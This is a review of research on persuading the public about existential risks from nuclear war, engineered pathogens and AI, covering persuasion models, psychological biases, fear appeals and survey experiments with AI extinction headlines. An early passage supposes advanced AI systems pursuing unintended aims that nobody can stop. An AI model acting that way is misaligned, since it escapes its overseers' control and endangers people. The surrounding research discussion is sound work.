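# Persuading the Public about Existential Risks from Advanced Technology

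## What campaigns about existential risk try to change

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). Because the loss must be permanent, he excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, since humanity could eventually recover from either. "Extinction" is also not enough as a definition by itself. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the species will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must be dying out early.

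Campaigners usually focus on three technologies. A large nuclear war could send up enough soot from burning cities to dim the sun for years and starve most of the survivors. A pathogen engineered to spread easily and kill most of its hosts could spread too fast for vaccines and quarantine to contain it. Advanced artificial intelligence could be fatal if systems more capable than people pursued unintended aims and nobody could stop them. Experts disagree about how likely each of these is and whether a war or a plague could kill everyone.

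Scientists, peace movements, charities and some technology companies have tried to make the public care about existential risks from advanced technology, but they mean different things by "care".

### Six outcomes that campaigns confuse

"Raising awareness" can mean at least six different results, and the same person can score high on some and low on others. A fairly ordinary example is Denise, an invented 53-year-old who dispatches school buses in Ohio.

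| Outcome | Meaning | Denise, on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Having heard of the risk | Has seen two news items about AI and extinction |
| Belief | Thinking the risk is real | Thinks it could happen, perhaps in her grandchildren's time |
| Concern | How worried a person says she is when asked | Ticks "somewhat concerned" |
| Salience | How high the issue ranks among the problems a person thinks important, especially unprompted | Names rent, schools and her mother's care; AI does not come up |
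| Policy support | Favouring a particular measure | Favours compulsory safety tests for AI |
| Mobilisation | Acting on the concern: writing to a representative, donating, protesting, changing a vote | Has done nothing, and chooses candidates on other grounds |

A pollster who asked Denise about concern and policy would count her as an ally, but she would never contact her senator's office. There seem to be many people like her. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet AI ranks low when people list the problems that matter to them. Even strong concern doesn't always lead to political action. In focus groups described in the paper, people cared deeply about AI and jobs but rarely thought of political action, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

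Support for a policy can be just as weak. Twenty years after publishing his influential theory of public opinion, the political scientist John Zaller reviewed it in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012). He highlights Gabriel Lenz's finding that American voters readily adopt their party leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when choosing whom to support.

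Polls can also miss opinions that matter. Political scientists call these latent opinions. In 1963, John F. Kennedy believed that voters would vote him out if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls at the time showed no such strong feeling, but he acted as if it existed, and Zaller thinks he may well have been right. Denise's silence about AI today is therefore weak evidence about what she would do after an accident.

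### The chain from exposure to action

Suppose a charity makes a thirty-second video about engineered pathogens and wants Denise to email her representative. The video has to appear on her phone (exposure). She has to look at it (attention), understand the danger and what the charity wants (comprehension), and agree (acceptance). She has to still agree when she has a chance to act (retention), and then write the email (action).

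The psychologist William McGuire set out the best-known version of this chain. His lists have twelve or thirteen steps, depending on the summary, and *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies* sorts them into reception and yielding. Reception runs from exposure to gaining knowledge, and yielding runs from a change of attitude to a settled new habit.

The arithmetic is unforgiving, because each step works only on the people who passed the one before. Take a million people and some invented rates: 40% see the video, 50% of those pay attention, 80% of those understand it, 20% of those agree, 50% of those still agree a month later, and 5% of those write. Then

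0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0008,

or 800 emails. If any one rate falls to zero, the total is zero however good the rest are. A brilliant argument that nobody sees persuades nobody, and neither does a famous advert that viewers misunderstand. Doubling any single rate doubles the result, so buying a wider audience can do as much as improving the argument, and may be easier.

Campaign planners have used the chain to set modest expectations. VERB, a US government campaign of the early 2000s, tried to get children aged nine to thirteen to be more active. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* (Huhman, Heitzler and Wong, 2004) explains that McGuire's model led the planners to expect to lose part of the audience at every stage, so they aimed for very high exposure.

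Exposure is also the step that researchers most easily forget. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness*, a study of brochures in doctors' waiting rooms, points out that most communication studies put the message directly in front of people, which secures attention that the message would otherwise have to attract. In the Institute of Medicine's *Communicating to Advance the Public's Health* (2015), Robert Hornik, a scholar of health campaigns, gives as his first principle identifying the behaviour the campaign is meant to change, and as his second working out how people will come across the message.

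Zaller's 1992 model, whose core he still defends, reduces the chain to three steps: receive, accept and sample. Reception depends mainly on how closely a person follows politics, according to *Testing the RAS Model*. People resist accepting arguments that clash with their existing outlook, but only if they know enough to notice the clash, according to the course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model*. This complicates the simple multiplication above, because the rates are not independent. The people who hear most about AI policy are also the best equipped to reject what they hear, while those who might accept it easily are paying attention to other things. A single message can also help at one step and hurt at another. A fear appeal (a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat) may gain attention but lose acceptance, and framing (the choice of which aspect of an issue to put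 first) can have similarly mixed effects.

In Zaller's account, "sample" refers to how people answer survey questions. They usually answer from whatever considerations come to mind rather than from a finished opinion, and recent considerations come to mind most easily. A survey taken five minutes after a video therefore partly measures how recently respondents watched it.

How people come to agree with something affects how long they keep agreeing. *Elaboration and Validation Processes* (Briñol and Petty, 2015) describes a 1981 experiment in which students read either strong or weak arguments for a new exam policy, from either an expert or a source with little credibility. Some were told the policy would start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years, after they had left. Students who expected to face the policy responded to the quality of the arguments and ignored the source,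 while the others did the reverse. If people see extinction as similarly remote, they may be judging the messenger and paying little attention to the arguments, but a campus exam policy is so different from extinction that the experiment cannot settle this.

Attitudes that rest on careful thought last longer, resist counter-argument better and predict behaviour better than those formed with little thought. In an experiment on prejudice that Briñol and Petty report, a message changed attitudes equally whether or not people thought hard about it, but the change lasted better in those who did. Even a durable attitude may not lead people to act. They also need to be confident that the attitude is right and to believe that a remedy exists, works and is within their power, a belief known as efficacy.

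The chain is mainly a planning tool, and people do not always follow its steps in order. Huhman and colleagues expected some younger children to go straight to playing outside without ever forming an intention to. Similarly, adults may sign a petition because a friend asked and form an opinion afterwards. People also forget arguments but keep the attitudes they formed from them, so testing what they remember is a poor way to measure whether they changed their minds.

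### How researchers measure persuasion

People who choose to watch a documentary about nuclear war are probably already more worried about it than people who don't, so comparing the two groups afterwards would overstate how much worry the film caused. Comparing viewers' answers from before and after the film is better, but a crisis in the news that week could also change their answers.

Random assignment deals with both problems. Researchers randomly decide who sees the message and who joins the control group, which sees nothing or something irrelevant (a placebo). With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, and both live through the same news. The persuasion effect is the average difference in an attitude or action between the groups afterwards. Survey experiments do this within a questionnaire, while field experiments do it in ordinary life, for instance by randomly choosing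 which towns receive an advert.

A good example, on a subject far from extinction, is *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 5,198 people online and tried to persuade some of them that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that US states charge their own residents. One group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case, others debated it by text with a chatbot, and the placebo group watched an unrelated video. Both the teacher and the chatbot raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so if 40% of the placebo group agreed and 53% of the video group did, the effect would be 13 points, though a press release could report it as a rise of about a third.

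Another measure averaged three questions, each answered on a five-point scale of agreement. The chatbot moved people by 0.36 points on this measure immediately and by 0.21 points five weeks later, and the teacher's video had almost exactly the same effect. A little over half of the effect therefore lasted, at least among the 3,412 people who answered again. The standard error of the first figure, a measure of how far chance alone might have thrown it off, was 0.027. Allowing about two standard errors on either side gives a plausible range of 0.31 to 0.42.

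Results in scale points are hard to compare across studies that use different scales, so researchers often convert them into standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation on a five-point question is 1.2, a shift of 0.24 points is 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of the public to about the 58th.

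These numbers exclude the cost of finding an audience, since the participants had signed up to take part. Chen and colleagues added that cost in a simulation and estimated about $100 per persuaded voter for ordinary campaign methods and $48 to $74 for chatbots, although chatbots were much harder to use on a large scale. Message tests (studies run to choose between messages) often rely on asking people how persuasive they find a message. Chen and colleagues warn against this shortcut because such ratings rarely track how much the message changes minds.

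Evidence on existential-risk campaigns comes from psychological theory, randomised experiments, message tests, field experiments in politics and advertising, opinion polls, and the history of earlier campaigns. Experiments are the best guide to a message's effects, but they usually leave out scale and political opposition, which polls and history cover.

### Persuasion, marketing, education and propaganda

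*Persuasion in Public Communication Campaigns*, a textbook chapter, lists nine scholarly definitions of persuasion. In the first, persuasion is an attempt to "manipulate" beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. This report uses a milder definition, in which persuasion is a deliberate attempt to use communication to change what people think or do.

Marketing involves more than advertising. A marketer studies an audience, divides it into segments (groups that share attitudes or habits), and may change the product, the price or the place of sale before writing any advertisements. Social marketing applies those methods to behaviour that benefits the public. The VERB campaign was social marketing because its staff not only ran advertisements but also worked with youth clubs so that children would have somewhere to play.

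Education and propaganda differ from both in how they treat the listener's judgement. A teacher who explains how a chain reaction works, and what deterrence theorists and their critics believe, has succeeded if the students can argue the matter well, even if some end up favouring the bomb. A campaigner against the bomb would count those students as failures. Propaganda is the most disputed of the four words, and people mostly apply it to their opponents. A workable definition is organised persuasion that relies on hiding its source, suppressing contrary evidence or lying. This definition covers a calm pamphlet with invented statistics but not necessarily a frightening film about nuclear war.

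### Is mass concern worth seeking?

Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, a group that studies how to mobilise the public on AI, argue that public attention to the issue matters. They say elected governments respond to public demand, at least in the constituencies that decide elections. When an issue gets little public attention, elites and institutions settle it among themselves. They expect this to favour the industry in the case of AI, and they point to new super PACs (American committees that can spend without limit on elections) that aim to elect legislators who would avoid regulating it. They also cite movements on civil rights, climate and gun rights that forced their issues onto the political agenda.

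Those movements all succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate a new campaign's chances. The same argument also relies on the fact that scholars credit nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable policy result since 1945. That fact fits the rival view at least as well, because an interest group can change policy without most voters noticing.

On that rival view, it is better to persuade officials, experts and party leaders. Zaller gives the central role in American politics to "policy demanders", the activists and interest groups who form coalitions to nominate candidates. Parties then offer what those groups will accept and what will appeal to particular blocs of voters, and he sees no reason to expect a party to adopt a policy simply because voters want it. He also thinks the evidence that leaders shape public opinion has never been stronger, which suggests persuading the leaders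 first. A few hundred legislators and their staff are also easier to reach than a nation and can absorb technical detail, and an expert warning such as the 2023 statement on extinction from AI can reach them directly. McGuire (1999), in *Developing Effective Persuasion Campaigns*, called the evidence for the impact of mass media "modest". A mass campaign may even backfire if the parties take opposite sides, since on Zaller's model their followers will tend to adopt their party's position.

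But Zaller gives little support for ignoring the public altogether. He lists fear of communism and hatred of taxes among the opinions that leaders could not easily shape and often chose not to fight. He also admits that he has no strong evidence for his revised picture as a whole, and he revives the older idea of an issue public, a minority with strong opinions on one narrow subject.

The support a campaign needs probably depends largely on who opposes the change it wants. Experts may be able to win a technical rule that no powerful group minds. A law that would cost large companies a great deal of money needs supporters whom politicians are afraid to lose. A slight rise in concern across the wider public will not supply them, but a much smaller number of people who would change their vote over the issue might.

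## Psychological theories of how people respond to talk of extinction

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why a warning that everyone could die might leave people unmoved. Most of these come from experiments about other topics, such as birds, floods and tooth decay. It therefore matters whether the original findings held up in later tests and whether they apply to extinction.

### Large numbers of deaths

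Scope insensitivity is the tendency to care little more about a large harm than about a small one. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Three groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

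Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, thinks concern for human lives comes largely from feeling, which barely changes when the number of lives is ten times larger. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), he and his colleagues asked students to judge aid programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees. The students valued a programme more if the camp held 11,000 people than if it held 250,000. *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, found that people gave an average of $2.38 to a hungry Malian girl called Rokia, but only $1.14 when the appeal consisted of statistics about millions of people.

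In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no such difference. Critics of the bird study point out that its questionnaire described even 200,000 birds as about 2% of the population, so respondents could reasonably have treated all three numbers as small. The refugee study also suggests that people respond to proportions, and in extinction the proportion lost is 100%.

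Extinction may also be a special case because very large death tolls trigger "a different mode of thinking", as Yudkowsky (2008) suggests in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned about extinction for two decades, says that people who would never hurt a child will remark that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. But Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that only 6% to 9% of their American and Chinese samples thought extinction within a century would be good. Another 21% to 27% thought it would be neither good nor bad, which is a bigger problem for campaigners.

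Coleman and colleagues also tried to correct scope insensitivity. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million. The comparison lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, so people noticed the difference in scale. But the comparison had no clear effect on how they divided resources between extinction and problems such as healthcare and homelessness.

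In another experiment, some participants spent ten to fifteen minutes learning to multiply the probability of a harm by its size, the calculation behind many arguments for preventing extinction. Most learned it well. The trained group had the same priorities as the untrained group, and its median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5% compared with 12%.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. They measured priorities on a scale from −3 (put the everyday problem first) to +3 (put extinction first). The untreated groups averaged +0.54 in one experiment and −0.68 in the other, two months later. Only the second group had just estimated how likely extinction was, so the order of the questions may have affected the answers more than either lesson did.

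### Events without precedent

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973). They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people judged most of them more common in first place, apparently because words beginning with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter, such as "make".

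That experiment now looks weak. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased Due to Availability?*, note that most consonants really are more common in the first position. They tested a wider set of letters and found little sign of availability. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more persuasive. Yudkowsky describes a 1979 study that counted reports of deaths in two newspapers. People's errors about how often different causes kill correlated closely with the papers' selective coverage (0.85 and 0.89, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

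He also cites research on people who live on flood plains and refuse heavily subsidised insurance. They seem to prepare for nothing worse than the worst flood they remember. Since nobody can remember an extinction, by the same reasoning people would think it very unlikely.

Surveys do not support this very well. In a survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. The median estimate in a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk was 6%. Such answers depend heavily on wording, though, and in an earlier study only about 3% of people expected extinction within a hundred years. Even so, a campaign would be rash to assume that its main problem is convincing people the probability is above zero.

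The availability heuristic may matter more for the kind of example people have in mind. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that films such as *The Terminator* help people imagine losing control of AI but make it seem like something that happens only in films. They contrast this with *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, whose viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and in some cases remembered bombed cities. They also cite a jump in searches about AI regulation in August 2025, after news coverage of Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide led to a lawsuit over a chatbot. The jump shows that a concrete case can attract attention, but the news coverage could have caused it without the availability heuristic playing a part.

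### Exponential growth and psychological distance

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that keep multiplying. Something that doubles every four months will double nine times in three years, reaching 512 times its original size. Someone who assumes every increase will be the same size as the first will expect it to be only 10 times as large.

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponentially growing numerical series and graphs. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct figure, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help. In *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans also underestimated the growth of the epidemic, and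 that correcting the mistake increased support for social distancing.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the same bias makes *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development, feel unrealistic. This is plausible, but the pandemic experiment is only partly comparable. Americans could see infections doubling in the daily figures, whereas people who doubt an AI forecast may understand the arithmetic but not believe that the growth will continue.

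Psychological distance is how remote something feels, whether in time, place, likelihood or the sort of people it affects. In a 1998 experiment by Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, students described activities planned for next year in terms of why they would do them, and activities planned for tomorrow in terms of how. Liberman and Trope concluded that people think about remote things more abstractly. Climate researchers took up the idea, partly because people who feel that climate change is close tend to be more concerned about it, though concern might itself make it feel closer. Van Valkengoed, Perlaviciute and Steg conclude in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change Is Overestimated* (2023) that most people already see climate change as near and that making it feel nearer does not reliably lead them to act.

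Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar argument from the self-reference effect, which is that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. Denise, the invented bus dispatcher, will probably forget a story about swarms of tiny machines sooner than one about a chatbot and a child her grandson's age. But the effect concerns memory, and is no reason to think she would disbelieve the story about the machines.

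### Is extinction uniquely bad?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war was bigger than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second would destroy the whole human future.

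Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of this on the public. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and left the type of catastrophe unspecified. They also cut the deaths in the middle outcome to 80%, to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. The researchers then asked those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They counted anyone who chose the latter as finding extinction uniquely bad.

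Different groups read different versions of the outcomes:

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long, wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

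*Share of those asked who found extinction uniquely bad.*

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and overlook the long-term future. The zebra and sterility versions make the immediate suffering less prominent, and more people then notice the additional loss that extinction brings. The sterility result is uncertain because the difference in the American sample could be due to chance. The reminder about the long-term future may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The wonderful future described to participants had no wars, crime or sadness, which no honest campaign could promise. Still, the changes in people's answers are large enough to suggest that many people accept the value of the future once someone mentions it.

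People can respond this way and still care about extinction. In a separate sample, 78% of Americans said extinction would be bad, and they rated the need to prevent it at 6 on a seven-point scale. A campaigner who says that AI could kill everyone now alive already appeals to what most people care about most. The campaigner needs the argument about future generations only when someone asks why extinction deserves more attention than a disaster that kills most people.

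Campaigners may misjudge this because their own views are unusual. Among people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause and answered the original wording, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad. The group is tiny, but its answers differ so much from the public's that an argument that persuaded a campaigner may be a poor choice for Denise.

People can think extinction is terrible without making it their top priority. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans whether reducing the risk should be society's highest priority, 63% agreed. But when another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The ranking comes closer to measuring salience because respondents had to weigh extinction against other issues rather than consider it alone.

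### Do reminders of death make people stop listening?

Trippenbach and colleagues think that extinction messages fail partly because they remind people that they will die. They say a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets attention, but people then protect themselves by playing down the danger and holding more tightly to what they already believe. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message.

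Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed terror management theory in 1986. It holds that people, knowing they will die, control the resulting dread by committing themselves to a culture whose values give life a purpose beyond survival. Reminding them of death should therefore make them defend that culture more strongly, a reaction the theory's supporters call worldview defence.

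In a typical experiment from 1994, some Americans wrote about their own deaths and others did not. Both groups then compared a writer who praised the United States with one who criticised it. Those who had written about death preferred the patriotic writer more strongly. By 2010, published experiments on terror management theory had an average effect of around 0.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a short writing exercise. Many of them had only a few dozen participants.

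*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports an attempt to repeat the 1994 experiment in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 people. Some laboratories designed their own version from the published description, while the others followed a procedure that several of the original authors had helped refine. Neither group found the effect. The pooled estimate was 0.07 standard deviations, with a plausible range of −0.03 to 0.17. The laboratories collected their data around the 2016 presidential election, and at least one original author had said they would not run a study about American patriotism at such a time.

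In *Not so terrifying after all*, Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) also failed to reproduce the effect. The combined effect across their experiments did not differ significantly from zero. However, a psychologist who has criticised the theory for decades reports that his own laboratory has reproduced the effect more than a dozen times.

A more modest part of the theory has survived. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had about 3,400 students in 11 countries write about either their own deaths or dental pain. Many of the students then filled in incomplete words, such as COFF_ _, which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced 0.17 more death-related words on average, out of a possible six. Thoughts of death came most easily straight after the writing, although the theory's founders had expected people to suppress them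 at first. Rife and colleagues point out that the students may have briefly kept death in mind just as they would any other topic.

Reminders of death probably do make people think about death, briefly and slightly, but the evidence that this makes them defend their worldview is poor. Even the original result would have been weak evidence for the claim about AI, because preferring a patriotic essay is very different from rejecting a safety warning. People may well avoid extinction messages because they avoid unpleasant messages in general, which requires no special theory of death. Trippenbach and colleagues' own test of 18 messages, in which extinction did worst, cannot distinguish between these explanations.

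### Fear appeals

Research on frightening messages began with a 1953 study in which Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students one of three lectures on dental hygiene. The most frightening lecture, with pictures of diseased gums, changed the students' habits least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified: people stopped paying attention, became hostile to the speaker, or forgot and played down the threat.

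Later experiments often found that fear worked. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, tried to explain the difference in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) with her extended parallel process model. In this model, a person who receives a warning first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial, she stops there. If it frightens her, she judges efficacy, meaning whether she has a workable remedy. If she thinks she does, she tries to control the danger. Otherwise she tries to control her fear, for instance by deciding that the warning is nonsense.

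Here is how the four combinations might look for Denise:

| Threat | Efficacy | Denise's view of AI | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | It could kill her family, and her senator is undecided on compulsory safety tests | Phones the senator's office |
| High | Low | It could kill her family, but the companies will build it whatever anyone does | Changes the channel and decides the scientists want publicity |
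| Low | High | It is a clever search engine, though safety tests would be easy to require | Signs a friend's petition and forgets it |
| Low | Low | It is science fiction, and politicians never listen anyway | Scrolls past |

Extinction warnings can easily leave people believing that something can be done about the risk, but not by them. Coleman and colleagues found that 92% of Americans believed humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. But when another group rated how much different actors could do, on a scale from 1 to 7, governments scored 5.8 and ordinary citizens 3.0. A campaign would need to show people how ordinary voters can affect what the government does.

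*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of the evidence, found that frightening messages tend to persuade people. It combined 127 articles, covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The average effect was 0.43 for messages that said people could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 for messages that said neither. Fear also worked better when the message asked for a single action, such as a vaccination, than when it asked for a lasting habit, which is mildly encouraging for campaigns that ask people to make one phone call.

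Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired. This is hard to reconcile with Witte's model, which predicts that a frightening message without a remedy will provoke defensiveness. But Dolores Albarracín, one of the review's authors, noted in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) that most of the studies compared more frightening messages with less frightening ones. She advised against relying on fear alone, and thought teaching people the skills they need to change would usually work better.

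Critics of the review object mainly to the kind of study it counts. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), a stricter analysis, included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour. Only six qualified, and in those a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* that the evidence does not support any positive effects of fear appeals. White and Albarracín (2018) replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* that laboratory experiments do show changes in behaviour.

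A more recent review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covers 54 articles and finds generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured behaviour. That study compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a frightening message and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

Six experiments are too few to prove that fear never works without efficacy, and the larger review relies heavily on what people say they think or intend. Both sides agree that efficacy helps, but neither can settle how far any of this applies to extinction, because most of the research is about getting people to protect their own health. A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of cancer even if nobody else quits, whereas Denise's phone call protects her only if many other people call too. Experiments with articles about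 AI, including one that compared fearful and hopeful versions, are closer to her situation.

### Worry fatigue and the finite pool of worry

Even if a frightening campaign works, it might take concern away from other causes. The psychologist Elke Weber popularised the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more worry about one danger leaves less for the rest. If she is right, campaigns about AI, nuclear war and climate change compete with one another even when they share supporters.

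The early evidence came from farmers in Argentina. Hansen, Marx and Weber reported in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (2004) that as the farmers grew more worried about the climate, they worried less about politics, although the political situation had not changed. Concern about climate change also fell in several countries during the recession that began in 2008, but so much else changed in those years that the fall is hard to interpret.

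The COVID-19 pandemic was a much tougher test, because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and their respondents considered it a bigger threat than the virus. In *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (2023), Sisco and colleagues also found that worry about climate change did not fall during the pandemic, although attention to it did.

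People's attention therefore seems to be more limited than their capacity to worry. A war or a recession could push AI out of the news and down people's lists of important problems, even if they still told pollsters they were "somewhat concerned" about it.

Worry fatigue is the separate idea that people may tire of hearing about the same danger. *Message Fatigue* (So, Kim and Cohen, 2017) developed a way to measure this for health messages and found that people who felt tired of a topic were also more annoyed by new messages about it and keener to avoid them. But people who disliked the messages from the start might also describe them as tiresome. To find out whether repetition causes these reactions, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear a warning once or many times and follow them for months.

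## Randomised experiments on messages about existential risk

Very few researchers have run randomised experiments on warnings about extinction. Most of this work is about AI, with one experiment on nuclear winter. Several of the best-known results come from studies that had no control group.

### News headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report by far the largest tests. The two political scientists ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer research surveys, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

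Participants in the extinction group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read five headlines about harms that AI already causes, or five about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

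In February, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. The researchers later realised that this question, which they call capability, might mix up how likely a problem is with how serious it would be. In May they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact, and in June they asked about all three.

Hoes and Gilardi had also preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning that they recorded their predictions before collecting the data. This stops researchers from searching the results for something impressive and then claiming to have expected it. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the message did nothing, is below 0.05. By that standard, 69 tests of messages that had no effect would still produce three or four significant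 results on average, so they adjusted their p-values upwards to allow for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
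| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

*Effects of reading the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks a result that stayed significant after the adjustment.*

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was 0.25 on a five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up by one step. The result on the ten-point scale, an increase of 0.31, is weaker because its adjusted p-value of 0.25 means that it could easily be chance. A ten-point scale has nine steps and a five-point scale has four, so 0.31 is about 3% of the longer scale, while 0.25 is about 6% of the shorter one. The headlines therefore seem to have only about half as much effect when people have more numbers to choose from.

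Because the control group read nothing, some of the effect may come from reading any bad news about AI. In February, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, which suggests that they partly made people more negative about AI in general. In June, participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms whichever headlines they had read. All this fieldwork predates the AI incidents of 2026, so people may now already have a different level of worry and respond differently to the same headlines.

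### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of extinction warnings say the warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday for this reason. They compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand, and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price replies that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that regulators will have to deal with both. He adds that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

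People who read the extinction headlines mostly did not become less worried about immediate harms, which is evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract people from those harms. The exception is the May result, in which they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower (adjusted p = 0.051). That narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, and a critic could fairly treat it as a warning sign.

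The June experiment was larger and found a rise of 0.11 points instead. The plausible range, calculated from the unadjusted p-value, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a distraction as large as the one in May is unlikely among the June participants. Two differences between the experiments might matter. Half of the May sample was British, and each May participant rated only one immediate harm, whereas June participants rated them all. Still, the overall pattern fits the evidence from the pandemic against a finite pool of worry.

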